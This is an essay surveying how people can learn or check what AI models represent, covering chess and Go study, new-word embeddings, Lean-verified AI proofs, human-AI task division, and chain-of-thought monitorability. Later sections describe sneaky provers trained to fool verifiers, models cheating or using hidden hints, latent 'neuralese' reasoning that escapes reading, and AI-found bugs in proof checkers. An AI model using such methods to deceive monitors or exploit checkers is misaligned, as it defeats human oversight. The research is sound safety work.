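The statistical evidence is also weaker than reported. The paper gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The gain is still probably more than chance. However, the scoring may have hidden some learning, because players in the last phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

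The study is good evidence that some of the world's best players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions for an hour. It is much weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts the vectors represent, and it didn't test whether they later used those concepts in their own games.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and its 37th move in the second game astonished experts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that the move reflected a general concept that people do not yet understand. Professionals soon began to study with programs of similar strength.

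In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to rate more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these became associated with better decisions.

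*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 750,000 moves by professional players from the years around the release of a strong program. Move quality improved most early in the game and among younger players.

These results show people improving in real games, which the chess study couldn't, but they don't show what the players learned. Openings are the easiest part of Go to memorise, so some of the improvement may come from copying moves without understanding the reasons for them. Nobody extracted concepts from the programs for these players. They had only the moves and evaluations, which may be enough when players can practise with a program every day.

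### New words for people and models

Chess players can learn a machine's concepts from board positions, but in most subjects people and machines share nothing like a board. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines will need new words, or *neologisms*. They describe two overlapping sets of concepts, H for people's and M for machines'. Some concepts belong only to machines (M − H), such as whatever produced move 37, and others only to people (H − M). Even in the overlap, a model's version of a concept such as "good answer" may differ from a person's, and a new word reminds people not to assume that the two are the same.

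A useful word also has the right level of detail. People would almost never need a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" conveys very little because it applies to everything. Hewitt and colleagues think a full, exact account of a network's mechanisms would be too detailed to be useful, while tests of a model's overall behaviour are too general.

One way to teach a language model a new word is to add a token to its vocabulary. Like every token, it has an *embedding*, the vector the model receives in its place. Training changes only this vector, not the model's weights or other embeddings, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

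Each training example has a prompt that contains the word, an answer that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. If w is the new word's embedding, x the prompt, y⁺ the fitting answer and y⁻ the other, training looks for the w that minimises the average of

L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where the loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to produce y⁺ rather than y⁻.

In the first experiment, the model Gemma had to write answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. It never met these limits when the prompt used the ordinary word "ensure", but did so much more often when a trained word replaced it.

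The second experiment aimed to make Gemma's answers more varied. Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance (1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69). Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for "different from before" on sets of answers in which a stronger model avoided repeating earlier answers. With this word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more.

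Both experiments teach human concepts to a machine, but a third teaches people one of the machine's concepts. Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Asking for an answer that was "extremely" this word produced rich, effusive writing, while asking for one that was "extremely not" produced a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu. Comparing the two can teach people something about Gemma's standards, but the scores differed only slightly (3.8 against 3.2).

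### Asking for a "lack" answer

A person can't read an embedding, so a new word helps people only if they can find out what it means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried asking the model. They trained a word that made a small version of Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms and got "lack" among the answers.

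When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model that had never received the trained embedding, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because their ordinary meaning doesn't explain their effect on models.

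To test a model's account of a new word, they put the account in the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the effect remained. A score of 0% means the model's normal behaviour, and 100% means behaviour like that of the training examples. Besides single synonyms, they tried longer descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a list of questions about the word. These are some of the results:

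| Concept | Trained word | Longer description | Best synonym tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most synonyms had a much weaker effect than the trained words. Some may also reflect the embedding a trained word started with. The word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "single" itself, which had almost no effect.

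The longer descriptions did far better, so a model can sometimes explain in plain English what a new word does without being trained to. But if a description works almost as well as the word, people didn't need the word to express the concept.

An independent test supports the same conclusion. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. On the same scale, the word for short answers scored 95.5% and an ordinary instruction 94.8%. For children's answers, the word scored 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. Using both words together lowered the score for children's answers to 23.4%. This is a problem for the proposal, because one of the promised advantages of words is that people can combine them.

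People had already named all of these concepts. A fairer test would use one that they can't easily describe. Hewitt and colleagues tried this by training a word for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word in its prompt, and 28% with five examples instead. This shows that a model can learn a concept that is hard to put into words, but the test didn't involve a person learning it.

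### Whether people need the new words

One objection to Hewitt and colleagues' proposal is that existing words are enough, because a long description can express any idea. They accept that this may be true but reply that long descriptions are awkward to use. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and would struggle to form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

Under this reply, the existing vocabulary could express machine concepts at length, which weakens the claim in the paper's title. But long descriptions are hard for people to use, because they can keep only a few chunks in mind at once. A new word can turn a page of description into one chunk once its user has learned what it stands for.

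Another objection is that researchers should instead map every feature and circuit in a model. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this is practical for large models, noting that biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without fully understanding the worm. Others hold that understanding should be exact, with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues ask where that would stop, since below the neurons are the code, the chip and eventually the atoms.

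These are good reasons not to rely on a complete map, but they don't show that new words are the best alternative. Sparse autoencoders and probes also pick out parts of a model at an intermediate level of detail, and people can label those parts in ordinary language. The case for new words is strongest where ordinary labels keep misleading people about what the model will do.

### The model as teacher

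The grandmasters couldn't ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes *agentic interpretability*, in which the model acts as a tutor. It holds a conversation over many turns, tracks what the user knows and has misunderstood, and offers help without waiting for the right question. The aim is to help the user understand the model better.

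They borrow a principle from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks they can do with guidance but not yet alone. In their imagined example, a language model with AlphaZero's skill finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres. It introduces a concept under a new name, sets puzzles just beyond the player's level and answers questions about them.

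A researcher can test whether this works by asking the player whether the concept applies in new positions and comparing the answers with the model's. If the model can't give reliable answers, the researcher can check instead whether the player's results improve. Such tests matter because a fluent tutor could leave people feeling that they understand when they don't. But the tests are expensive, and they are hard to repeat because every conversation goes differently. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in students during development, though a method that works on them may not work on people.

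A model that teaches people its concepts may also be wrong about itself. Kim and colleagues note that models often can't explain why they do well on some tasks and badly on others, much as native speakers use grammar rules they can't state. A deceptive model could also mislead its student. For high-stakes safety work, Kim and colleagues recommend methods that inspect the model's internals instead. They also suggest combining inspection with teaching, by changing a model's activations while it explains itself and checking whether its explanations match the effects. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments with students.

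### Concepts out of reach

The most serious objection to this view is that people may be unable to learn some of what machines have learned. AlphaZero's strength comes partly from calculation. In one puzzle, it kept the queens on the board and allowed an attack on its own king because it had found a tactical reply several moves later. The grandmaster thought the reply was very hard to spot and would have worried about the attack. Schut and colleagues accept that people can't acquire a machine's computing power, but they hope people can learn some of the ideas found with it.

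The chess study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The grandmasters were shown only the few concepts that had passed a test of teachability, and the student in that test was a neural network. A concept that a network learns quickly may still depend on more details than a person can keep in mind.

Teaching is also slow. Together, the four grandmasters spent about 20 hours on the study, including the tests, and solved 11 more puzzles at the end than at the start. Less expert students might need much longer, or a different method.

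But supporters of this view don't need people to learn all of the machine's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues want to name concepts that are just beyond what people already understand. Teaching can also be worth the effort in the long run, because a player who understands an idea can use it without a computer and pass it on to others, while a translator has to run again for every new case.

Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on what the concept is about. A better way to play a chess position will remain useful after AlphaZero is obsolete, as would a new sign of disease discovered by a medical model. Knowing that "lack" makes Gemma brief is useful only while people use models that respond to the word that way. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so a person who studies one model's peculiarities may have to start again before getting much use from what they learned.

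## Fourth view: divide the work between person and machine

On the fourth view, people set the question and judge the result in their own terms, the machine works in whatever form is most efficient, and only what passes between them has to be readable. Someone who only wants a correct answer may not need to learn the machine's concepts or read a translation of them, unlike the grandmasters, who studied AlphaZero's moves to improve their own play.

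This division works best when an answer is much easier to check than to find. If a program factors 8,051 into 83 × 97, a person can check the factors with one multiplication, however the program found them. Few questions have such a simple check, but formal proof provides one for much of mathematics.

### A theorem in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, together with a program that checks them. This short file proves that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1:

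```
import Mathlib

theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ x + 1 := by linarith
  have h2 : 0 ≤ (x + 1) * (x - 1)^2 := mul_nonneg h1 (sq_nonneg (x - 1))
  have h3 : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x + 1) * (x - 1)^2 := by ring
  rw [h3]
  exact h2
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The statement begins at "theorem" and introduces a real number x and an assumption h, that −1 ≤ x. The claim follows the last colon before ":=", and the proof follows ":=". The proof shows that x + 1 isn't negative, that its product with a square isn't negative either, and that this product equals the original expression.

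A person has to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on, such as those of ℝ and ≤. Lean checks every step of the proof. For example, if h3 gave the product as (x − 1)(x + 1)², Lean would reject the proof.

This proof is so short that skipping it saves little. But on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, while the statement of the hypothesis takes only a few lines on top of Mathlib's definitions.

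### What people still have to check

The Lean and Mathlib communities declared the proof correct a day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed for AI-written proofs:

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Do independent checkers accept the proof?

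Only the first calls for a mathematician's judgment. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib before the proof appeared. Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded it to suit the proof, as the German news site KIberblick points out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026).

Computers answered the other three questions. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker finished checking the whole proof in under half an hour.

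People then have to trust the checkers. Lean sends every proof through its *kernel*, a small program that decides whether to accept it, so they don't have to trust most of the software that helped to write the proof. But *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models found a series of bugs in the kernel and in other checkers in 2026. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. A false proof that exploits a bug in one of them would probably fail in the others. Breitner also wrote a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, and it accepted the Riemann proof too.

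### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the entries of a square matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. The plus sign makes the permanent of a large matrix much harder to compute, even though the formula looks simpler.

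Anthropic's paper proves that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix by additions and multiplications takes at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations, where Ω hides a constant factor. Lance Fortnow explains the result in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. No polynomial number of operations nᵏ is enough, because nᵏ equals 2^(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for any fixed k. The determinant, by contrast, needs only polynomially many operations.

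The paper has 70 pages and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean. In *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, Faisal (2026) noted that no human mathematician had checked the paper when Anthropic posted it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson accepted the result anyway. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) regards the Lean proofs as certifying correctness well beyond what a journal would normally demand. But his sketch of how the arguments work begins "From what little I understand so far".

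The following day OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In a cube, which has six faces, a path of at most three edges connects any two corners. The conjecture held that in any number of dimensions, the maximum number of edges needed to connect two corners grows only polynomially with the number of faces and dimensions. When writing *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it had a Lean certificate.

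Huiberts could already use the theorem because she needed only its exact statement, not its proof. The simplex method, a standard way to find the best solution to a planning problem, traditionally moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polyhedron. It can't always finish in polynomial time if it visits only exact corners, according to the new theorem. Huiberts and colleagues had shown earlier that versions which slightly perturb the problem's bounds do run in polynomial time. From the two results, she concluded that such perturbations provably speed up the method.

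Understanding the proof is a separate job. Kalai, who led an online effort to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010, reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* (2026) that a colleague is planning a seminar to study the new results. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student in 1985, long before AI proofs, he checked every step of a difficult manuscript but could not explain the intuition behind it when his adviser asked. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

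So Lean takes over work that never guaranteed understanding. But mathematicians want more from a proof than confirmation that it is correct, because its ideas may solve other problems. Fortnow had to follow the outline of the VP ≠ VNP proof before he could say that it provides no technique for settling P versus NP. For readers who want the ideas, dividing the work postpones the problem of readability but doesn't remove it. *AI, Math, the document-drop*, an October post on the same blog, predicts that people will produce enlightening accounts of the AI proofs, but slowly. Some already have. Aaronson describes a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. AI supplied the main ideas, and the three human authors verified the argument and then simplified it.

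### Errors in the specification

The main objection to this division is that nothing checks whether the formal statement matches what people meant. The checker only verifies that the proof establishes that statement. If somebody changed ℝ to ℤ in the example above, a similar proof would still pass, but the theorem would cover only whole numbers, not x = ½. *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates mathematics into Lean, warns its language model about this kind of mistake.

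Other mistakes are harder to see. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects formal statements from 18 real Lean projects, and the commit history of one project records the repair of a theorem that applied to almost nothing. The theorem is about random quantities that behave like a gambler's winnings from fair bets. Before each round, the expected winnings should be zero, and the actual winnings should become known only afterwards. The older version required the winnings to be known before the round. Winnings that are already known and have an expected value of zero must be zero, so the theorem applied only to gamblers who never won or lost anything.

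In a large project, the meaning of a statement can depend on definitions in many files. The main theorem of one project on Brownian motion depends on 227 definitions and results, from which a program selected 14 for people to review. Reviewing those 14 takes much less reading than the full proof, but it still takes expertise. Qiu and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the reviewing. The best of six models judged 82.7% of 197 statements correctly. Since 110 of the statements had errors, always answering "wrong" would have scored 56%. Another AI model had supplied most of the reference answers, and a person decided the uncertain cases, so the score partly measures agreement between models.

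A related complaint is that a valid Lean proof may not confirm the argument in the paper that accompanies it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof of the theorem about x³ − x² − x + 1, based on the wrong factors (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT found the right factors and returned a valid proof, which could have misled a reader into thinking the original argument was correct.

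Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One bound in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest bound in the Lean code needs five. They grant that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but say it doesn't establish every argument in the paper. That matters to a reader who wants to reuse those arguments, but not to someone who only needs the theorem.

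Defenders of formal proof can reply that people have far less to check than before, and that they can check it in advance. Many theorems use the same Mathlib definition, so its users have many chances to notice a mistake. People can also test a new definition by asking for examples. Requiring a proof that the gambling theorem covers at least one game with real wins and losses would have exposed the error at once. This reply is strong for old conjectures, whose statements experts have agreed on for decades. It is weaker for new theories with hundreds of new definitions, and it hardly applies where nobody can write down a formal statement.

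### When a division of labour pays

No checker can certify that a diagnosis is right or that a house is worth its price. In such cases, a person and a machine can still share the work if they tend to make different mistakes. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trace these differences to two sources, information and ability. A radiologist may know a patient's history, while the machine has only the scan. Even when both have the same image, the machine may detect smaller variations in it, or the person may need fewer examples to recognise a rare condition.

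Hemmer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of gain. Suppose a machine values a house at $300,000 and a person values it at $340,000. If the house is worth $335,000, the team does best to use the person's figure. This is an *inherent* gain, which comes from following whichever member is more accurate in each case. If the house is worth $320,000, the team makes a *collaborative* gain by averaging the two figures, which gives the right answer that neither had alone.

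In the first experiment, a program estimated house prices from a table of facts, and people saw its estimate together with a photo that the program didn't have. In the second, people classified images with help from one of two programs, one of which differed more from people in its abilities than the other did. Differences in information and ability both increased the inherent gains, and teams did better than either member alone. People saw only the program's suggestions, so they didn't have to understand how it represented houses or images. Most experiments, however, find that teams do worse than the AI alone.

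One way to reach the inherent gains is to stop asking for joint decisions and send each case to one side. Here is an invented example with 1,000 scans, which a program sorts into clear and unclear ones:

| | Right on 800 clear scans | Right on 200 unclear scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 776 (97%) | 140 (70%) | 916 |
| Doctor alone | 736 (92%) | 170 (85%) | 906 |
| Clear scans to the machine, unclear ones to the doctor | 776 | 170 | 946 |

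The doctor is worse than the program overall but still improves the result, and has to read only a fifth of the scans. The improvement depends on which scans the program sends to the doctor. If it sent 200 at random, the expected total would be 914, slightly worse than if the program read them all.

The doctor's time also costs something. If p is the chance that each side is right, it pays to send a scan to the doctor when

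(p_doctor − p_machine) × (cost of a mistake) > (cost of the doctor's time).

Suppose a person reads 85% of unclear scans correctly and the program reads 70% correctly. If a mistake costs $100 and a human reading costs $10, an unclear scan is worth sending to the person, because doing so saves an average of 0.15 × $100 = $15 in mistakes. If a new program were right about 80% of these scans, the saving would fall to $5, less than the cost of the reading, and the program should handle them. Updating the model can therefore change which scans are worth sending. Designers can train a program to make this choice, which researchers call *learning to defer*, but it needs up-to-date estimates of both the person's and the program's accuracy.

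### Answers that a weaker reader can check

When a person has to judge a machine's answer and no formal checker exists, designers can try to make the answer easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a *prover–verifier game*. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions to school maths problems in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, rated as correct. In the sneaky role, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

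The verifier became harder to fool over several rounds, and people with little time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to be correct. The boundary between person and machine was readable only because training had rewarded readability there, and that reward competed with the reward for correct answers.

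Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied 84,396 pieces of written reasoning by 12 open models that had no such training. The pieces covered maths, science and logic questions. They gave two small models progressively longer opening parts of each piece and had them finish the problem from each point. The score is a small model's average accuracy over these starting points. A piece scores 0.6 if the small model fails until it has been given 40% of the reasoning and succeeds from then on.

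More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less, though the correlation was weak (−0.39) and hardly changed when Roytburg and colleagues allowed for length. Some of the 12 models show how loose the link is:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for accuracy | Rank for helping small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 |
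| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the best on both measures, so a capable model can produce reasoning that weaker readers are able to follow. To check whether small models did well simply because the reasoning mentions the answer early, Roytburg and colleagues removed everything from the first mention of the answer onwards. The rankings stayed broadly similar.

The score is a better guide to what small models can use than to what people can. Several of the most helpful models wrote long, repetitive reasoning, which a person might find harder to follow than a concise argument. Even for small models, finishing a problem is a different task from finding errors in someone else's solution. The score gave some indication of how well weak models could check reasoning in maths and logic, but it was less informative for questions that depended on facts.

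### Labelling features by the million

One machine can also interpret another's representation. A sparse autoencoder for a large model may have millions of dictionary entries, and each needs a label before people can use it. At one minute per entry, a person working full-time would need more than eight years to label a million entries. Researchers therefore have language models both write the labels and check them.

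A model checks a label by reading some new texts and predicting, from the label alone, which of them the entry will be active in. Suppose the entry is active in 50 of 100 texts, so guessing would give about 50 correct predictions. If the label "food" gives 65 and "chocolate in recipes" gives 90, the second label is better, and no person has to read the texts to find that out. People can then search the labels for a topic that concerns them and examine only the entries they find.

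This divides the work as formal proof does, but with a much weaker checker. Lean's kernel follows fixed rules, while a language model that scores labels can miss the same errors as the model that wrote them. A high score also shows only that a label is useful to a language model. Like Gemma's word "lack", the label could still mislead the people who search for it.

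## Whether models should go on reasoning in words

A chain of thought already serves both people and machines, because the model works from the same text that a person or another model can check for cheating or deception. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. It is fragile because competition could push developers towards models that reason more in activations, which people can't read. Researchers call such reasoning "neuralese" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

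People who want one shared representation would keep models reasoning in words, while those who prefer translation could accept reasoning in activations if their tools interpreted it well enough. The choice depends on how much reasoning in words reduces performance and how much oversight would be lost without it.

### Room for information and usable information

An activation with room for 65,536 bits could hold as much information as nearly 4,000 tokens of about 17 bits each. Tokens in real text carry fewer than 17 bits on average, because grammar and context make many of them easy to guess.

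In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) put the comparison in general terms. N tokens from a list of V carry at most N log₂ V bits. If a model instead takes T steps in activations, with g vectors of d numbers at each step, the limit is

T × g × d × B,

where B is the number of reliable bits in each number. B can be well below 16, since some of the differences between activations are only noise. Even reliable bits may describe something irrelevant to the problem.

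A model also has to learn to use the extra capacity of activations. When Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to reason in activations and gave it feedback only on its final answers, it did no better than a model that answered immediately. Most of the training signal reached the first reasoning step, and the model learned little at the later steps.

A model that reasons in words can still access its earlier activations, so words mainly limit how many calculations it can do in sequence, each depending on the last, before it has to write something down.

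### A reward for keeping to one language

Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model little reason to keep its reasoning readable. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model it had trained this way, R1-Zero, mixed languages in its chain of thought. When training the next version, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to

(words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought).

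DeepSeek rewarded its model for the proportion of words in its chain of thought that were in the language of the question. For an English question, a chain of thought with 180 English words out of 200 would earn 0.9. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but kept it because people found the result easier to read.

This directly measures the loss from one kind of readability, but its scope is narrow. The model reasoned in words with or without the reward, so the result doesn't show how much the model could gain by reasoning without them.

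### Replacing written steps with activations

*Latent reasoning* models reason without words. In Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model uses the activation from its last layer directly as the next input after each reasoning step, instead of picking a token. After a fixed number of these latent steps, it returns to ordinary text for the answer. Training starts with written solutions and replaces their steps with latent ones in stages. A later method, CODI, trains one model to reason both in words and in latent steps, and makes its activations just before the answer similar in the two cases.

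Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, compared both methods with written reasoning and with answering at once. These are their results for a model with about a billion weights, on school arithmetic and on logic puzzles about which categories something belongs to. The step counts include the tokens of the answer:

| Method | Arithmetic: correct | Arithmetic: steps | Logic: correct | Logic: steps |
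|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.1% | 4.2 | 87.8% | 8.6 |
| Written reasoning | 59.4% | 29.7 | 95.2% | 42.6 |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 10.2 | 97.6% | 14.7 |
| CODI | 56.0% | 13.2 | 99.0% | 17.7 |

CODI nearly matched written reasoning on arithmetic in less than half as many steps, and both latent methods did better than written reasoning on the logic puzzles. Taken alone, these figures make reasoning in words look inefficient.

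But the latent steps contributed little to the logic results. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent reasoning short, the models almost always gave the same answers to the logic puzzles, even with no latent steps. Models that reasoned in words still needed 47–98% of their steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models on the same data to answer in all three ways: at once, after reasoning in words, or after latent reasoning. On the logic puzzles, latent reasoning now scored within 0.4 percentage points of answering at once. Its earlier advantage had probably come from training on worked solutions.

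On arithmetic, these models scored 3.5 to 29.3 points higher with written reasoning than with latent reasoning. With latent reasoning, they scored at most 5.9 points higher than when they answered immediately.

Experiments with GPT-2 show that greater capacity doesn't guarantee better answers. The model's written solutions took about 28 tokens, which carry at most about 440 bits, while six latent steps of 768 numbers can hold about 74,000 bits at 16 bits per number. Yet written reasoning solved 41.6% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 33.1% for Coconut and 42.2% for CODI, which both use latent reasoning. For models of this size, latent reasoning saves steps but doesn't reliably improve the answers.

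### Recovering the steps

Latent reasoning may also be easier to read than it looks. In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's arithmetic problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the task is to find how long she spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the model's output matrix to turn each latent step into a ranked list of tokens, 30, 40 and 70 ranked first at successive points.

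They searched for complete solutions of this kind among the top ten tokens at each step, and also allowed numbers from the question. They found a correct solution for 65–93% of the right answers, depending on the model. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up only 2–8% of the time, so the length of the lists doesn't explain the result.

That search requires a known solution. A second method generates calculations that could have produced each number and tests them by changing the question. For example, if the question is changed so that Carmen solved 6 crosswords, the 30 should become 60. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, this method found a solution behind 93% of right answers when each calculation had to pass one of three tests, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The share fell by up to 49 percentage points with the larger model.

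Both methods worked less often on wrong answers, where a person would most want an explanation. The models had learned from written solutions, which may be why their latent steps resemble those solutions. A model that developed latent reasoning without such examples could be much harder to read.

### Measuring monitorability

To compare written and latent reasoning as tools for oversight, researchers need a score. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model, and OpenAI tests it in three ways:

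- Change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the answer.
- Give the model a problem with only a few possible solutions, and ask the monitor which one it used.
- Measure a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and ask the monitor to predict it.

*Monitoring Monitorability* calls the score g-mean². It is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags every case scores 1 × 0 = 0. The score can be high even if the chain of thought doesn't faithfully describe the computation, as long as it helps the monitor predict the behaviour.

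In 2025, OpenAI found that monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and two large reinforcement learning runs did little to make reasoning harder to monitor.

OpenAI also trained a series of models, varying the computation used in the first stage of training by a factor of a hundred. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slightly lower ability that a developer accepts in exchange a *monitorability tax*. This is closer to the trade-off in question than DeepSeek's result, but OpenAI trained each size only once and measured ability only on maths, science and coding.

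### Monitoring without a written trace

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) applied the first kind of test to latent reasoning. The researchers added a hint to each question by having the user suggest the correct answer. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer only when the hint was present. The monitor saw only the version with the hint, so it had to judge whether the model would have given the same answer without it.

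The researchers first trained the models to use hints, since some had ignored them. They then trained monitors to read either text or activations. The scores below are for kinds of question that the monitors hadn't trained on. Each is the chance that a monitor gives a higher rating to a random case of hint use than to a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Model | What the monitor reads | Maths | General questions |
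|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Text | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Latent steps turned into tokens | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Activations | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| No reasoning | Activations | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The subject mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words. In maths, the model worked out one number and then gave another as its answer in 79% of cases where it used a hint and 4% of cases where it didn't. On general questions, a model can write a plausible argument for almost any answer, so the monitor had much less to notice.

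These results support the case for translation, but only for small models and a single behaviour. The monitors that read activations were also trained on labelled examples of hint use, whereas a language model without that training scored 0.87 on maths by reading the written reasoning. This difference in training matters because people often don't know in advance what kind of misbehaviour to train a monitor for.

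### Looped transformers

A model can also do more reasoning in activations without giving up its chain of thought. In a *looped transformer*, each token's activation passes through the same layers several times before the model chooses the next token. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of the open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs through its 22 layers twice. It therefore does the computation of 44 layers while storing the weights of 22.

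Looping saves memory for weights, but the second pass takes as much arithmetic as another 22 layers would. Raschka describes a comparison of looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, number of weights and working memory. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8–18% less training computation to predict text equally well. A developer who gave up looping would therefore need about 7–22% more training computation, far below the hundredfold or greater increase for weight-sparse models. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports savings of 50–90%, but doesn't name the studies or say what they held equal.

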